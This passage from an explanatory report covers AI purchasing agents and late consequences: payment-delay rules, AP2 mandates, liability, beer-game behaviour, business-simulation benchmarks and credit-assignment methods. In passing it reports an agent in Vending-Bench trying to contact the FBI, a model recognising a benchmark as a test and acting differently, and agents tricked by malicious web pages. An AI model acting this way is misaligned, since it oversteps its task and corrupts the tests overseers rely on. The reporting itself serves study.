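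The most serious objection concerns the exemptions. A payer could bypass the lag for an urgent payment or put a trusted payee on an exemption list, and the paper acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to do either. A fraudster who can talk someone into sending their savings to a stranger can probably also talk them into using an exemption. A delay before a new exemption takes effect would help, but it would make the list useless for the urgent payments that justify it.

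Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft rules of November 23, 2026 dropped both the one-hour lag and a proposed annual ceiling on money coming into certain accounts. The remaining measures are voluntary for the customer. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), customers could nominate another adult to approve transfers above a limit they set. If the trusted person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer. Under the April lag, a payment would have gone through if nobody reacted, so the new version is stricter for those who choose it. The new version won't apply to transfers on UPI, India's dominant instant payment system.

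The draft would also let customers set their own limits per payment, per recipient and per day, as MK reported in *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud* (2026). A daily limit would catch the agent with the 18 small payments. It would also avoid the lag of a cloud spend cap if the bank checked the limit before each payment went out. A "stop switch" would block all new payments by the customer at once, but existing recurring mandates would continue, so an overseer who used the switch to stop an agent would have to cancel those separately. Comments are open until December 14, and most of the rules would apply from July 2027.

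Evidence that these delays reduce fraud is missing. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance sets out plans to collect data from banks but contains no results, and the Indian paper describes the British, Singaporean and Swedish measures without any figures on their effects. Comparing British fraud before and after October 2024 wouldn't isolate the effect of the new holds, because the reimbursement rules started only three weeks earlier. In India, the value of reported fraud tripled in 2024 and then barely changed in 2025 with no delay in place, so a flat year after a delay was introduced would be weak evidence that it worked.

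The most useful figures would be the share of held payments that turned out to be fraudulent and the share of fraudulent payments that banks held. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the grounds for each hold, its length, the payment's value, and whether the payment eventually went through. Those records allow a rough estimate of the first figure, although a refused payment isn't always fraudulent. The second figure also requires a count of the frauds that banks let through, many of which are discovered weeks later.

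Even if the holds work on people, they may do little for agents. The Indian lag relied on the payer having second thoughts, but an agent that has mistaken boxes for filters will probably confirm the order an hour later because it is looking at the same information. The British hold requires suspicion of fraud or dishonesty, so an agent's honest mistake doesn't qualify, although a payment might if a criminal's web page tricked the agent into making it. Some orders reach British banks through a payment-initiation service, a licensed firm that starts payments on a customer's behalf. Banks should treat these orders like the customer's own unless they have evidence for treating them differently, so an agent that paid through such a service would get no extra scrutiny just for being an agent.

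A hold can also confuse the agent. In the British consultation, some respondents worried that a merchant who had not received the money would assume the order was cancelled and keep the goods, even though the payment could still arrive days later. A purchasing agent whose order stalled this way might buy from another supplier and pay twice, so it needs to be able to tell a pending payment from a failed one.

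### How an agent proves that it may pay

Payment systems usually check that the right person is paying and assume that this person wants to buy. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced, is based on the observation that this assumption fails when an agent does the buying. The cautious solution is to have the user approve every purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets an agent pay merchants but requires this approval, according to Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is little more than a faster checkout button.

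AP2 allows both approaches. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the payment firms that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it directly.

If the user is absent, a manager at the filter company might approve limits in advance: this supplier, at most $700, by Friday. The manager does this on a screen that no language model controls, since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The resulting "open" mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other program can use them. The agent then fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of its contents and price. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and sends them with the open ones. The supplier checks the basket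 against the manager's limits, and the firm that holds the card details checks the payment. Both use ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Each side then issues a signed receipt.

Several of these rules restrict how much an agent can do before anyone sees the result. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt ended in a rejection, which prevents it from making several purchases on one approval. Eco, a vendor that explains the standard, says a payment mandate for repeat purchases can set a budget, a list of allowed payees, a range of dates and a maximum number of payments. A mandate for ten payments of up to $200 each thus limits the loss to $2,000, however long the invoices take, if every verifier enforces it.

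The mistake with the boxes would still get through. At $600 the order is below the limit, and it goes to the right supplier before Friday. Even a limit of twelve items might not stop it, because the basket contains twelve boxes. Wagman describes a similar case, in which an agent plans a family vacation within a $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Wagman proposes a mandate that also records the user's priorities and the cases in which the agent must ask, such as anything nonrefundable. A program can easily check whether a booking is nonrefundable, but "a hotel near the beach" is harder to check unless someone specifies a distance.

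Visa and Mastercard are developing their own standards, and India has one for UPI. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that UPI's operator put off the launch planned for September while it awaited clearance from the central bank. The open issues include user protection and who is liable when an agent goes wrong.

### Who pays for a loss that surfaces after six weeks

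Suppose nobody at the filter company opens the boxes for six weeks. Whether the company can get its $600 back depends on what went wrong and how the agent paid.

If a thief used the company's card details, the payment was unauthorized, and the card networks' 120-day limit for disputing it has not passed. If the thief had taken the money by ACH debit instead, the company's two banking days to dispute it would have ended more than a month earlier.

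If the manager's mandate had allowed only $500, the signed records would show that the $600 order broke the limit and that the supplier and the payment firm both let it through. AP2 is meant to supply this kind of evidence so that payment networks can establish who is liable, but its specification leaves the process for resolving disputes to others.

The boxes are the hardest case, because the agent stayed within its mandate and the supplier delivered what the basket listed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. In US law, a consumer can dispute a credit card charge for goods that did not arrive as agreed, while the rules for debit payments mainly cover unauthorized transfers and errors by the bank. Neither set of rules fits a case where the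 agent ordered the wrong thing and the supplier delivered it correctly. If a customer gives someone the means to make debit payments, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. It is unclear how this applies to a program. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), the agent can't be held responsible under existing US law, so the loss has to fall on a person or a company.

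Indian law starts out more favorable to the customer. The bank has to prove that the customer is liable, as ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026) explains. But in a March 2026 draft, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) counted a payment as authorized if a third party made it under a mandate registered with the bank. An agent's payment might well fall under that definition. The signed mandate that protects the user when an agent oversteps its limits could then help the bank prove that the user authorized a bad purchase.

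Wagman argues that no current rule divides such a loss among the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform and the payment firm, and suggests asking which of them could have prevented it most cheaply. In the filter case, that was arguably the supplier, since a warning at checkout that the product now comes in boxes of ten would have cost almost nothing. On the panel that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney favored making AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would encourage providers to build better agents, but it would not clearly cover the filter case, because the agent broke no explicit limit.

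Until such a rule exists, the company's best protection is a contract that it negotiates before the agent starts buying. It could ask the supplier for a longer return period and ask the agent's provider to cover misread orders. Both terms would have to last longer than six weeks to help here.

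## How well do people and AI agents act when consequences come late?

Contracts and refund rules determine who pays for a mistake that is discovered late, but the delay also affects what the buyer does next. For example, someone in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap toward hot, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded a few seconds later. Each turn made sense given how cold the water felt, but the person turned the tap again before the first turn had taken effect.

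### Why late results lead to overshoot

Suppose the filter company uses 200 filters a day and its stock has fallen 100 short of the target. Each day the purchasing agent orders 200 filters to replace the ones used, plus a fraction *k* of the gap it sees. Deliveries take τ (tau) days, so today's extra filters match the gap as it was τ days ago. If *x*(*t*) is the gap on day *t*, then

x′(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

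where x′(t) is the rate at which the gap changes. The equation would be the same if deliveries were instant but the agent's stock figures were τ days old.

The outcome depends on the product *k*τ, where *k* is the strength of the correction and τ is the delay. If *k*τ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap closes smoothly. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the stock overshoots the target and swings around it, but the swings shrink over time. Above π/2, the swings grow.

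Both thresholds come from trying a solution of the form e^(λt), which works only if λ = −k·e^(−λτ). A swing that neither grows nor shrinks requires an imaginary λ, which first occurs when kτ reaches π/2. A smooth decline requires λ to be a negative number, −s, which gives s·e^(−sτ) = k. The left side can't exceed 1/(eτ), so a smooth decline is impossible when kτ is above 1/e.

If delivery takes four days and the agent corrects half the gap each day, *k*τ = 2. The agent orders 50 extra filters a day, which start arriving on day 4 and close the gap by day 6. But the agent keeps ordering extra until day 6, so the surplus grows until day 10, when the company has 150 filters too many. The agent then cuts its orders too far, and between days 17 and 18 the company is 208 short. Each swing is nearly 40% larger than the one before, until orders reach zero and the agent can't cut them further.

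If the agent corrects only 9% of the gap per day, *k*τ is 0.36. It starts by ordering nine extra filters a day, and the shortage falls to 64 on day 8, 34 on day 12, 17 on day 16 and 8 on day 20. It never overshoots, but the company is short of filters for weeks. To correct half the gap each day without overshooting, the agent would need deliveries within about 18 hours.

The agent can avoid this trade-off by keeping track of what it has already ordered. Each day, it can subtract the filters on the way from the gap and order half of the remainder. For a gap of 100 filters, it orders 50 extra on the first day, 25 on the second and so on, and the total never exceeds 100. This requires an accurate record of its past actions and a good idea of what each one will do.

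### What people do in the beer game

People often fail to keep track in this way. The classic evidence comes from the beer game, a role-playing exercise developed at MIT. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analyzed how students and executives played it.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers order beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory. Orders and shipments both take time, so beer arrives weeks after a player asks for it. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customers' orders. Customers order four cases a week at first and eight a week from week 5 on.

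The teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark. Sterman calculated the benchmark by simulating an ordering rule with its best settings and the same limited information the players had, so a perfect player might have done better. As stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25, and stocks peaked at 40 cases about five weeks later. Customers' weekly orders had risen by only four cases, but the factory's orders rose from four to an average peak of 32. This growth in swings from one link of a supply chain to the next is called the bullwhip effect.

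To find the cause, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × goods on order)

Here *a* is the strength of the correction, like *k* above, and *b* is the share of the goods on order that the player took into account. A player with *b* = 0 forgets an order until it arrives, and so keeps ordering more to fill the same gap. The best setting was *b* = 1, which let players correct the whole gap at once without causing swings. The average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of their goods on order into account.

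The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, which is good evidence that the players behaved roughly as it describes. Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors, so the results come from 11 of 48 games. The discarded teams may well have been more confused, in which case the tenfold cost is an underestimate.

Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once and their own orders were the cause. This affects what they learn, since a player who blames the customers will try to predict them better next time. Uncertainty about demand can't fully explain the swings, because the bullwhip effect still appeared when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how demand was distributed.

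Sterman also ran the game with the fitted rules in place of the players. Costs fell by about 5%, because the rules applied the players' strategies without their random week-to-week changes.

Language models show some of the same weaknesses. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) reports that models amplified orders much as people do in AIM-Bench, a 2025 test of models as inventory managers. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied models in the beer game itself and found another source of swings. A model can place different orders in different runs even when demand and stock are identical. A supplier can't tell this random variation from a real change in demand, so it may respond to noise.

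### A quarter at the produce wholesaler

In the beer game, a player who orders too little pays a penalty but never loses a customer. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) adds that possibility in SMB Bench, a simulator that puts an agent in charge of buying for a produce wholesaler for 90 days. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with standing accounts. Every morning the agent starts a new conversation and remembers only what it has written in a notebook. It can search the sales records, compare suppliers' quotes, place orders and update its notes before it ends the day.

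Some consequences of a purchase arrive late, and others are never recorded. If a product runs out, the sales log doesn't show how many shoppers wanted it. In some versions of the simulation, an account that receives less than it ordered orders less in future, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce that account's volume by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this with shortfall cover, a standing instruction to buy missing goods at a local market at 6 a.m. But the market charges about two and a half times the wholesale price, and the agent needs the same cash for its next orders.

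Each of the six simulated businesses comes in three versions that look identical on the first morning. In the normal version, accounts tolerate short deliveries. In the customer-loss version, they respond to short deliveries by ordering less. In the supplier-shock version, they do the same, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also becomes more likely to deliver late or cancel. If an agent changes its behavior equally in all three, the consequences probably didn't prompt the change. The simulator can also restore any past morning exactly and continue with a different order, which shows what a missed action would have been worth.

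Sixteen models played every business and version three times, producing 859 valid quarters. Bansal and colleagues compared them with three programs that use no language model. The simplest is a fixed rule that orders from the cheapest supplier based on the last 14 days of sales, with a buffer of a day and a half.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | +$16,923 |
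| Scripted expert | +$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

Only the three models in the table beat the fixed rule on average, and none did so in every run. The scripted expert has only the information the models have. It follows wholesalers' usual practice of combining orders to save on delivery fees, holding enough stock to last until deliveries arrive, and protecting every account from the first day.

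The models' main mistake was buying too little, the opposite of the mistake in the beer game. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues examined in detail bought less than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42% in weight, and the runs that bought less earned less. Buying too little can sustain itself because an empty shelf produces low sales figures, which seem to justify a small order. But the models also fell short of their own forecasts, stocking less than 60% of the predicted demand in 107 of the 136 cases where they wrote a forecast down. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, but broccoli was then out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

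Bansal and colleagues found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted, after a week of empty shelves, that it should order more, but the models raised their orders in only eight of them. When the simulator replayed these episodes with the orders recommended in the notes, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

Lost customers were harder to recognize. In 69 (21.4%) of the 323 quarters with accounts that reacted to short deliveries, the models wrote down the connection between falling orders and their own shortfalls. They also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of the note in only 12 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not turn on cover until day 71. Sterman's players made the same error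 when they blamed their customers.

The 3.7% is not a success rate, because it excludes agents that had turned on cover in the first two days. An agent that protects its accounts from the start has few shortfalls to notice. By day 14, GPT-6 Astra was already covering 93.5% of its account orders and Gemini 4 Argon all of them. A fairer measure of how often explanation led to action is 12 out of 69, or about one in six, though this also leaves out agents that acted late or protected only some accounts. The 21.4% may also be too low, since notes and reasoning summaries don't record everything that influences a model.

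The matched versions provide a stricter test. Bansal and colleagues measured how much each model's cover rose between day 14 and the end of the quarter, and compared the customer-loss version with the normal one. None of the nine models raised its cover clearly more in the customer-loss version. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its cover by 13 percentage points when customers were leaving, but by almost 26 points when they weren't. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the clearest difference in the right direction, raising its cover by 6.8 points more when customers were leaving, but two of its 18 runs accounted for most of that difference, and the 95% interval ran from −2.8 to 17.9.

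Gemini 4 Argon responded well in one run. It covered two of its six accounts on day 2. On day 10 it found that the two covered accounts had kept up their orders while the other four had cut theirs by about half, and it covered those four that morning. It could make this comparison because it had covered only some of its accounts at first. An agent that treats all its accounts alike has nothing to compare and can easily mistake the effect of its own actions for a slow season.

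Agents that start fresh each day also depend on their notes to connect a cause with an effect weeks later. The simulator rejects notes above a certain length, with an instruction to save them in parts. Gemini 4 Argon often failed to do this, and in 15 of its 54 runs it saved nothing for at least 40 days. Those runs scored far below its average. An agent with better memory software might avoid the problem entirely.

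### Do agents fail to notice, to attribute or to act?

An agent can respond badly to a late consequence because it doesn't notice the change, blames the wrong cause, or understands the cause but still acts wrongly. STOCKTAKE separates the last of these from the first two. An agent runs an electronics importer for 26 weeks, ordering stock by sea or air. Six hidden conditions change, including port congestion, a failing supplier and a rise in demand. The agent sees only symptoms, such as ships waiting longer for a berth, and must write a reason for each weekly order.

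Deb and Krishnan scored each agent on a scale set by two programs. The program that scores 0 tops up to a fixed level every week and ignores the symptoms. The program that scores 1 uses probability theory to infer the hidden conditions from the same observations that the agent receives. This second program has an advantage because it knows the exact probabilities in the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

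The four models each named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores differed widely. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, while Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23. The two models with negative scores would have done better to ignore the symptoms, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two.

Some agents ordered too much and others too little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure, but ordered 80 units when it already had 117 on the way. That came to nearly ten weeks of demand, and the storage costs continued long after the canal reopened. Players of the beer game make the same mistake. During a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left but ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit, even though it had identified that the port was holding them up. Agents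 need to consider when outstanding orders will arrive as well as how many units they contain.

Demand still exceeded stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when an agent had correctly named a problem, depending on the model. The rate was lower, 11% to 19%, in weeks when the agent had missed a problem, because the problems that agents noticed were also the worst. The shortage rate is therefore a poor measure of how well each model acts on a correct diagnosis, and Deb and Krishnan don't use it to rank the models.

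STOCKTAKE makes attribution fairly easy because its instructions describe the six hidden conditions, and the agent can't cause or change them. In SMB Bench, the agent isn't told whether its customers will react, and it has to discover that its own earlier behavior is the cause. The two studies count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the large gap between about 86% and 21% suggests that current models are good at recognizing a problem from a known list and much worse at discovering that they caused one. In both tests, many models acted poorly even after finding the correct explanation.

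Delay only partly explains this last failure. Deb and Krishnan cite an earlier experiment with simple repeated choices, in which models reasoned correctly in 87% of decisions but still often chose the option with the best results so far over the one they had just worked out to be better. A late penalty probably makes this habit worse, because nothing bad happens at first when the agent ignores its own conclusion.

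### Longer simulations of a whole business

Simulations that run for a year or more give a less precise diagnosis. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 models, three times each, on running a simulated software company for 500 days with $1 million in starting cash. The agent pays for advertising and research immediately, but the revenue arrives weeks later and unhappy customers leave only after some time. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished with more than the starting $1 million. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million, while a fixed rule made $15.8 million. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs.

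Chen and colleagues also asked the agents every week to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that later went bankrupt. This fits the idea that foreseeing late effects helps, although a generally stronger model would be better at both forecasting and business. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting cash. This weakens the case for blaming delay, because a shorter simulation requires much less long-range planning, though it also leaves less time to recover early spending.

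*CEO Arena* (2026), in which agents run competing companies for 500 days, has a similar result. Its fixed rule came fourth among nine competitors and never went bankrupt. Fixed rules do well in all four of these studies:

| Study | Simulated task | Models that beat the fixed rule on the study's main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 90 days of produce buying | 3 of 16 |
| Deb and Krishnan | 26 weeks of importing | 2 of 4 |
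| Chen and colleagues | 500 days of running a software company | 0 of 16 |
| *CEO Arena* | 500 days of competing companies | 3 of 8 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried many settings of their rule in the simulator and reported the best, and the rule in *CEO Arena* also came from a search over simulated worlds. The models had no such practice. The buying rules in SMB Bench and STOCKTAKE are closer to ordinary textbook methods. They count goods on order and respond the same way every week, both of which Sterman's players found difficult. A company that hands its purchasing to an agent could therefore run a simple rule alongside it and ask for an explanation whenever the two differ a lot.

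Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the oldest of these business simulations. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, emailing suppliers whose goods arrive a few days later. Every model had runs that failed, sometimes because the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that its goods had arrived when they were still on the way. It failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee continued. The failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still averaged $2,218 in net worth, more than the $844 of the one person who tried the task for five hours, but one person's result is a poor measure of human ability.

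The second version runs for a full year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times the best model's average. That figure is calculated, and the published results don't show anyone earning that much in the simulation.

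An agent can score low for reasons other than handling delay badly. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came third of 16 in SMB Bench but only 12th in Vending-Bench 2. The model recognized the test and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions, and it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. These suspicions may have made it cautious, in which case it might order quite differently for a real business.

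### Can training help an agent act on late consequences?

Bansal and colleagues also used their simulator to train Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with open weights. They trained it on four of the businesses, used the fifth to develop the method, and kept the sixth for a final test.

Two simpler approaches failed first. The first rewarded the model for single restocking decisions, which raised its score on those decisions but lowered profit over the full 90 days, since products share delivery trucks and cash. The second trained a related model to copy 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs of stronger models. That model made errors that ended the run early in 17 of 24 trials, and it never beat the run it was continuing from. One likely reason is that the records left out the stronger models' private reasoning.

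The final method uses the stronger models' runs as starting points. The simulator restores a morning between days 60 and 85 of an archived run, and the model being trained plays from there to the end of the quarter four times. All four attempts have the same history and the same later chance events as the archived run, so any difference in profit must come from decisions made after that morning. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it makes more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in attempts that earned 1 more likely and the choices in the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that morning.

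The model completed more runs when trained with a yes-or-no reward than with a reward based on profit. Bansal and colleagues tried using the profit in dollars, with a penalty of about $65,000 for a run that broke down. When one of four attempts broke down, the other three looked excellent by comparison, even if they had done badly. The share of runs that the model completed fell from 100% to 69% over four rounds of training, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no reward.

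On the sixth business, the trained model was more consistent than the untrained one. It switched off a customer's protection 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three. Its recognition that empty shelves hide demand barely changed, from 84.7% to 85.6%, so training seems to have improved how the model used its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. In its worst quarter, the untrained model received one normal onion order from a customer it had recently shortchanged, concluded that short deliveries did no harm, and switched off protection 31 times in two days. The resulting shortfalls cost it $4,177 in lost future business.

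The effect of training on profit is uncertain. The trained model lost $4,495 per quarter and the untrained one lost $5,984, a difference of $1,489 (standard error $1,133, 95% interval about -$700 to $3,700). On the fifth business, the trained model did $1,203 better, but only because the untrained model failed to finish one quarter. Without that quarter, the trained model did $859 worse.

Both versions of the model were told to protect all accounts from the first day, a rule the researchers had derived from the training businesses' records. The study therefore doesn't show that the model worked out the delayed effect for itself. Training made the model better at following a good rule when the rule's short-term costs were visible and its benefits were not.

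SMB Bench is also limited because all six businesses are simulations of one trade, with customers who react to shortfalls as the designers specified. Bansal and colleagues kept only the delayed effects that would cost an inattentive buyer at least 0.25% of revenue in at least four of the six businesses, and dropped four other kinds of change because they did too little damage. The results therefore show how models handle delayed effects that are large enough to matter, but not how often a real wholesaler meets them.

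Consistently protecting customers also created a problem. The trained model held less than a day's worth of stock on average, though its suppliers took more than a day to deliver, so it kept buying at the expensive local market. It spent $11,868 there per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Available wholesale offers on credit would have avoided about 90% of that spending. In five of the 12 test quarters, the model ran short of cash and could no longer pay to protect its customers.

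## How does a learner credit an action whose reward comes late?

The training method in SMB Bench made every order in a winning attempt more likely, including orders that made no difference or did some harm. The useful orders stand out only after many repetitions, and the number depends on how the learner divides the credit.

### One choice in fifty

Suppose the filter company's agent makes 50 choices a month, each between two options, and for now it picks at random. At the end of the month it earns a reward of 1 if the production line has run without stopping, and 0 otherwise. Only the choice of bearing affects the reward. A good bearing always keeps the line running and a poor one always stops it, but the agent isn't given this information.

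The simplest rule credits each of the 50 choices with the reward minus the average reward of 0.5. After a good month, the learner shifts its preferences half a unit toward the options the agent picked, and after a bad month it shifts them half a unit away. Its preference about bearings always shifts toward the good one, because only that bearing earns a reward. Each of the other 49 preferences shifts one way as often as the other, so on average it doesn't move. The rule is therefore right on average, even though each month it credits 49 choices that had no effect.

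After *n* months, the preference for the good bearing has grown by *n*/2, while each of the others has typically drifted by about √*n*/2. After 100 months, the growth is 50 units and the typical drift is about 5. In a table with a separate entry for each choice, the drift would do no harm. But in a neural network, all the choices depend on the same parameters, so drift in the other 49 preferences disturbs the preference for the good bearing. The combined drift is about √(49*n*)/2, which is larger than the growth until month 49. A learner that knew that only the bearing mattered would need one month.

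Chance makes this much worse. Suppose a good bearing only raises the probability of an uninterrupted month from 45% to 55%. The useful movement is then 0.05 units a month, while the credit is still half a unit. The useful movement takes 100 months, or about eight years, to match the noise if the learner credits only the bearing, and 5,000 months, or more than 400 years, if it credits all 50 choices.

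The factor of 50 holds only if the choices are independent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that no universal multiplier links noise to the number of steps. But the problem grows with longer tasks. In one set-up of SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, agents took about 64 turns per task, and a wrong command at turn 3 received the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

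Many developers still train agents this way, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The agent attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the average reward across these attempts from each attempt's reward, usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and applies the result to every action in the attempt. This adjusts for the difficulty of the task but doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

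### Passing credit back in time

Discounting is the oldest way to give some actions more credit than others. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a $100 loss 500 actions later counts as 66 cents, since 0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.0066. An agent would learn to save a dollar on a bearing even if the bearing's failure 500 orders later loses $100. This is bias, an error that more data does not remove. But discounting also lowers variance, the scatter caused by chance, because it shrinks the effect of later lucky and unlucky events. With γ at 0.9986, the same loss would count as about $50, but much of the variance would return.

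Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, reduces the scatter in another way. The learner keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the return it expects from each situation, or state, *s*. When the agent moves from *s* to the next state *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the learner calculates its surprise, δ, and corrects the estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the step size, the share of the surprise that the learner adds to its estimate. The learner can update before the final outcome because it uses *V*(*s*′) in place of everything that will happen later.

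In a chain of four states, the agent orders a bearing (A), the warehouse stores it (B), a mechanic fits it (C) and the machine runs (D), after which a reward of 1 arrives. All estimates start at zero, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. In the first episode, or run through the chain, there is no prediction error until the reward arrives, so only D's estimate changes, rising to 0.5. In the second, the move from C to D produces a positive error because D's estimate is now above zero, and C's estimate rises to 0.25.

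| Method and episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD, after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| TD, after episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| TD, after episode 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| TD, after episode 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Traces (λ = 0.9), after episode 1 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo, after episode 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Credit moves back by one state per episode. In a chain of 50 states, the first state's estimate would need about 100 episodes to reach half its proper value. That figure assumes a fixed α. If the learner instead averages all its experience, by setting α to 1/*n* on the *n*th visit, it needs around 10²¹ episodes. With a fixed α, however, the estimates never settle if rewards are noisy. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates TD needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially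 with the delay.

Monte Carlo learning (last row) waits until the episode ends, then moves every estimate toward the actual return. It has no bias, but every chance event between the action and the outcome affects each estimate.

Eligibility traces lie between these two methods. Each state has a trace, *e*(*s*), that records how recently the agent was there. At every step the learner multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and then corrects every estimate in proportion to its trace:

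V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

The parameter λ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary TD, to 1, which amounts to Monte Carlo. With λ at 0.9, the surprise at D reaches A in the first episode at 0.9³, or 73%, of full strength. In a chain of 50 states, less than 0.6% of it would reach the first state.

Traces also treat recent actions as the most important. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that this uses time as a proxy for cause. If the bearing was the first of the month's 50 choices, the most credit for an uninterrupted month goes to the last choice, perhaps a box of pens.

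TD also has a weakness when the learner can't observe the full state. Suppose the stock record lists "bearing in stock" for good and poor bearings alike. A TD learner forms one estimate for that state, an average over both kinds, and passes it back to both purchases, so it never learns a difference between them, however many episodes it sees. Monte Carlo and traces with a high λ avoid most of this error because they connect the purchase to the outcome directly.

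Language models can learn from the same surprises. A second network, called a critic, estimates the value of each state, and the learner scores an action by the surprises that follow it, weighting a surprise *l* steps later by (γλ) to the power *l*. According to Zhang, AgentPRM, which trains its critic this way, needed about an eighth as much data as Monte Carlo labeling. But a critic for a large model takes up a lot of memory and is hard to train, so GRPO does without one.

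### Credit from forecasts and from hindsight

Neither a trace nor a discount depends on an action's effects. Two methods from 2018 and 2019 try to measure those effects, and most current methods are based on one or the other.

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced, turns the problem into forecasting. A neural network reads the episode step by step and predicts the final return after each action. The reward for an action is the change in the forecast:

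reward for step t = forecast after step t − forecast after step t − 1

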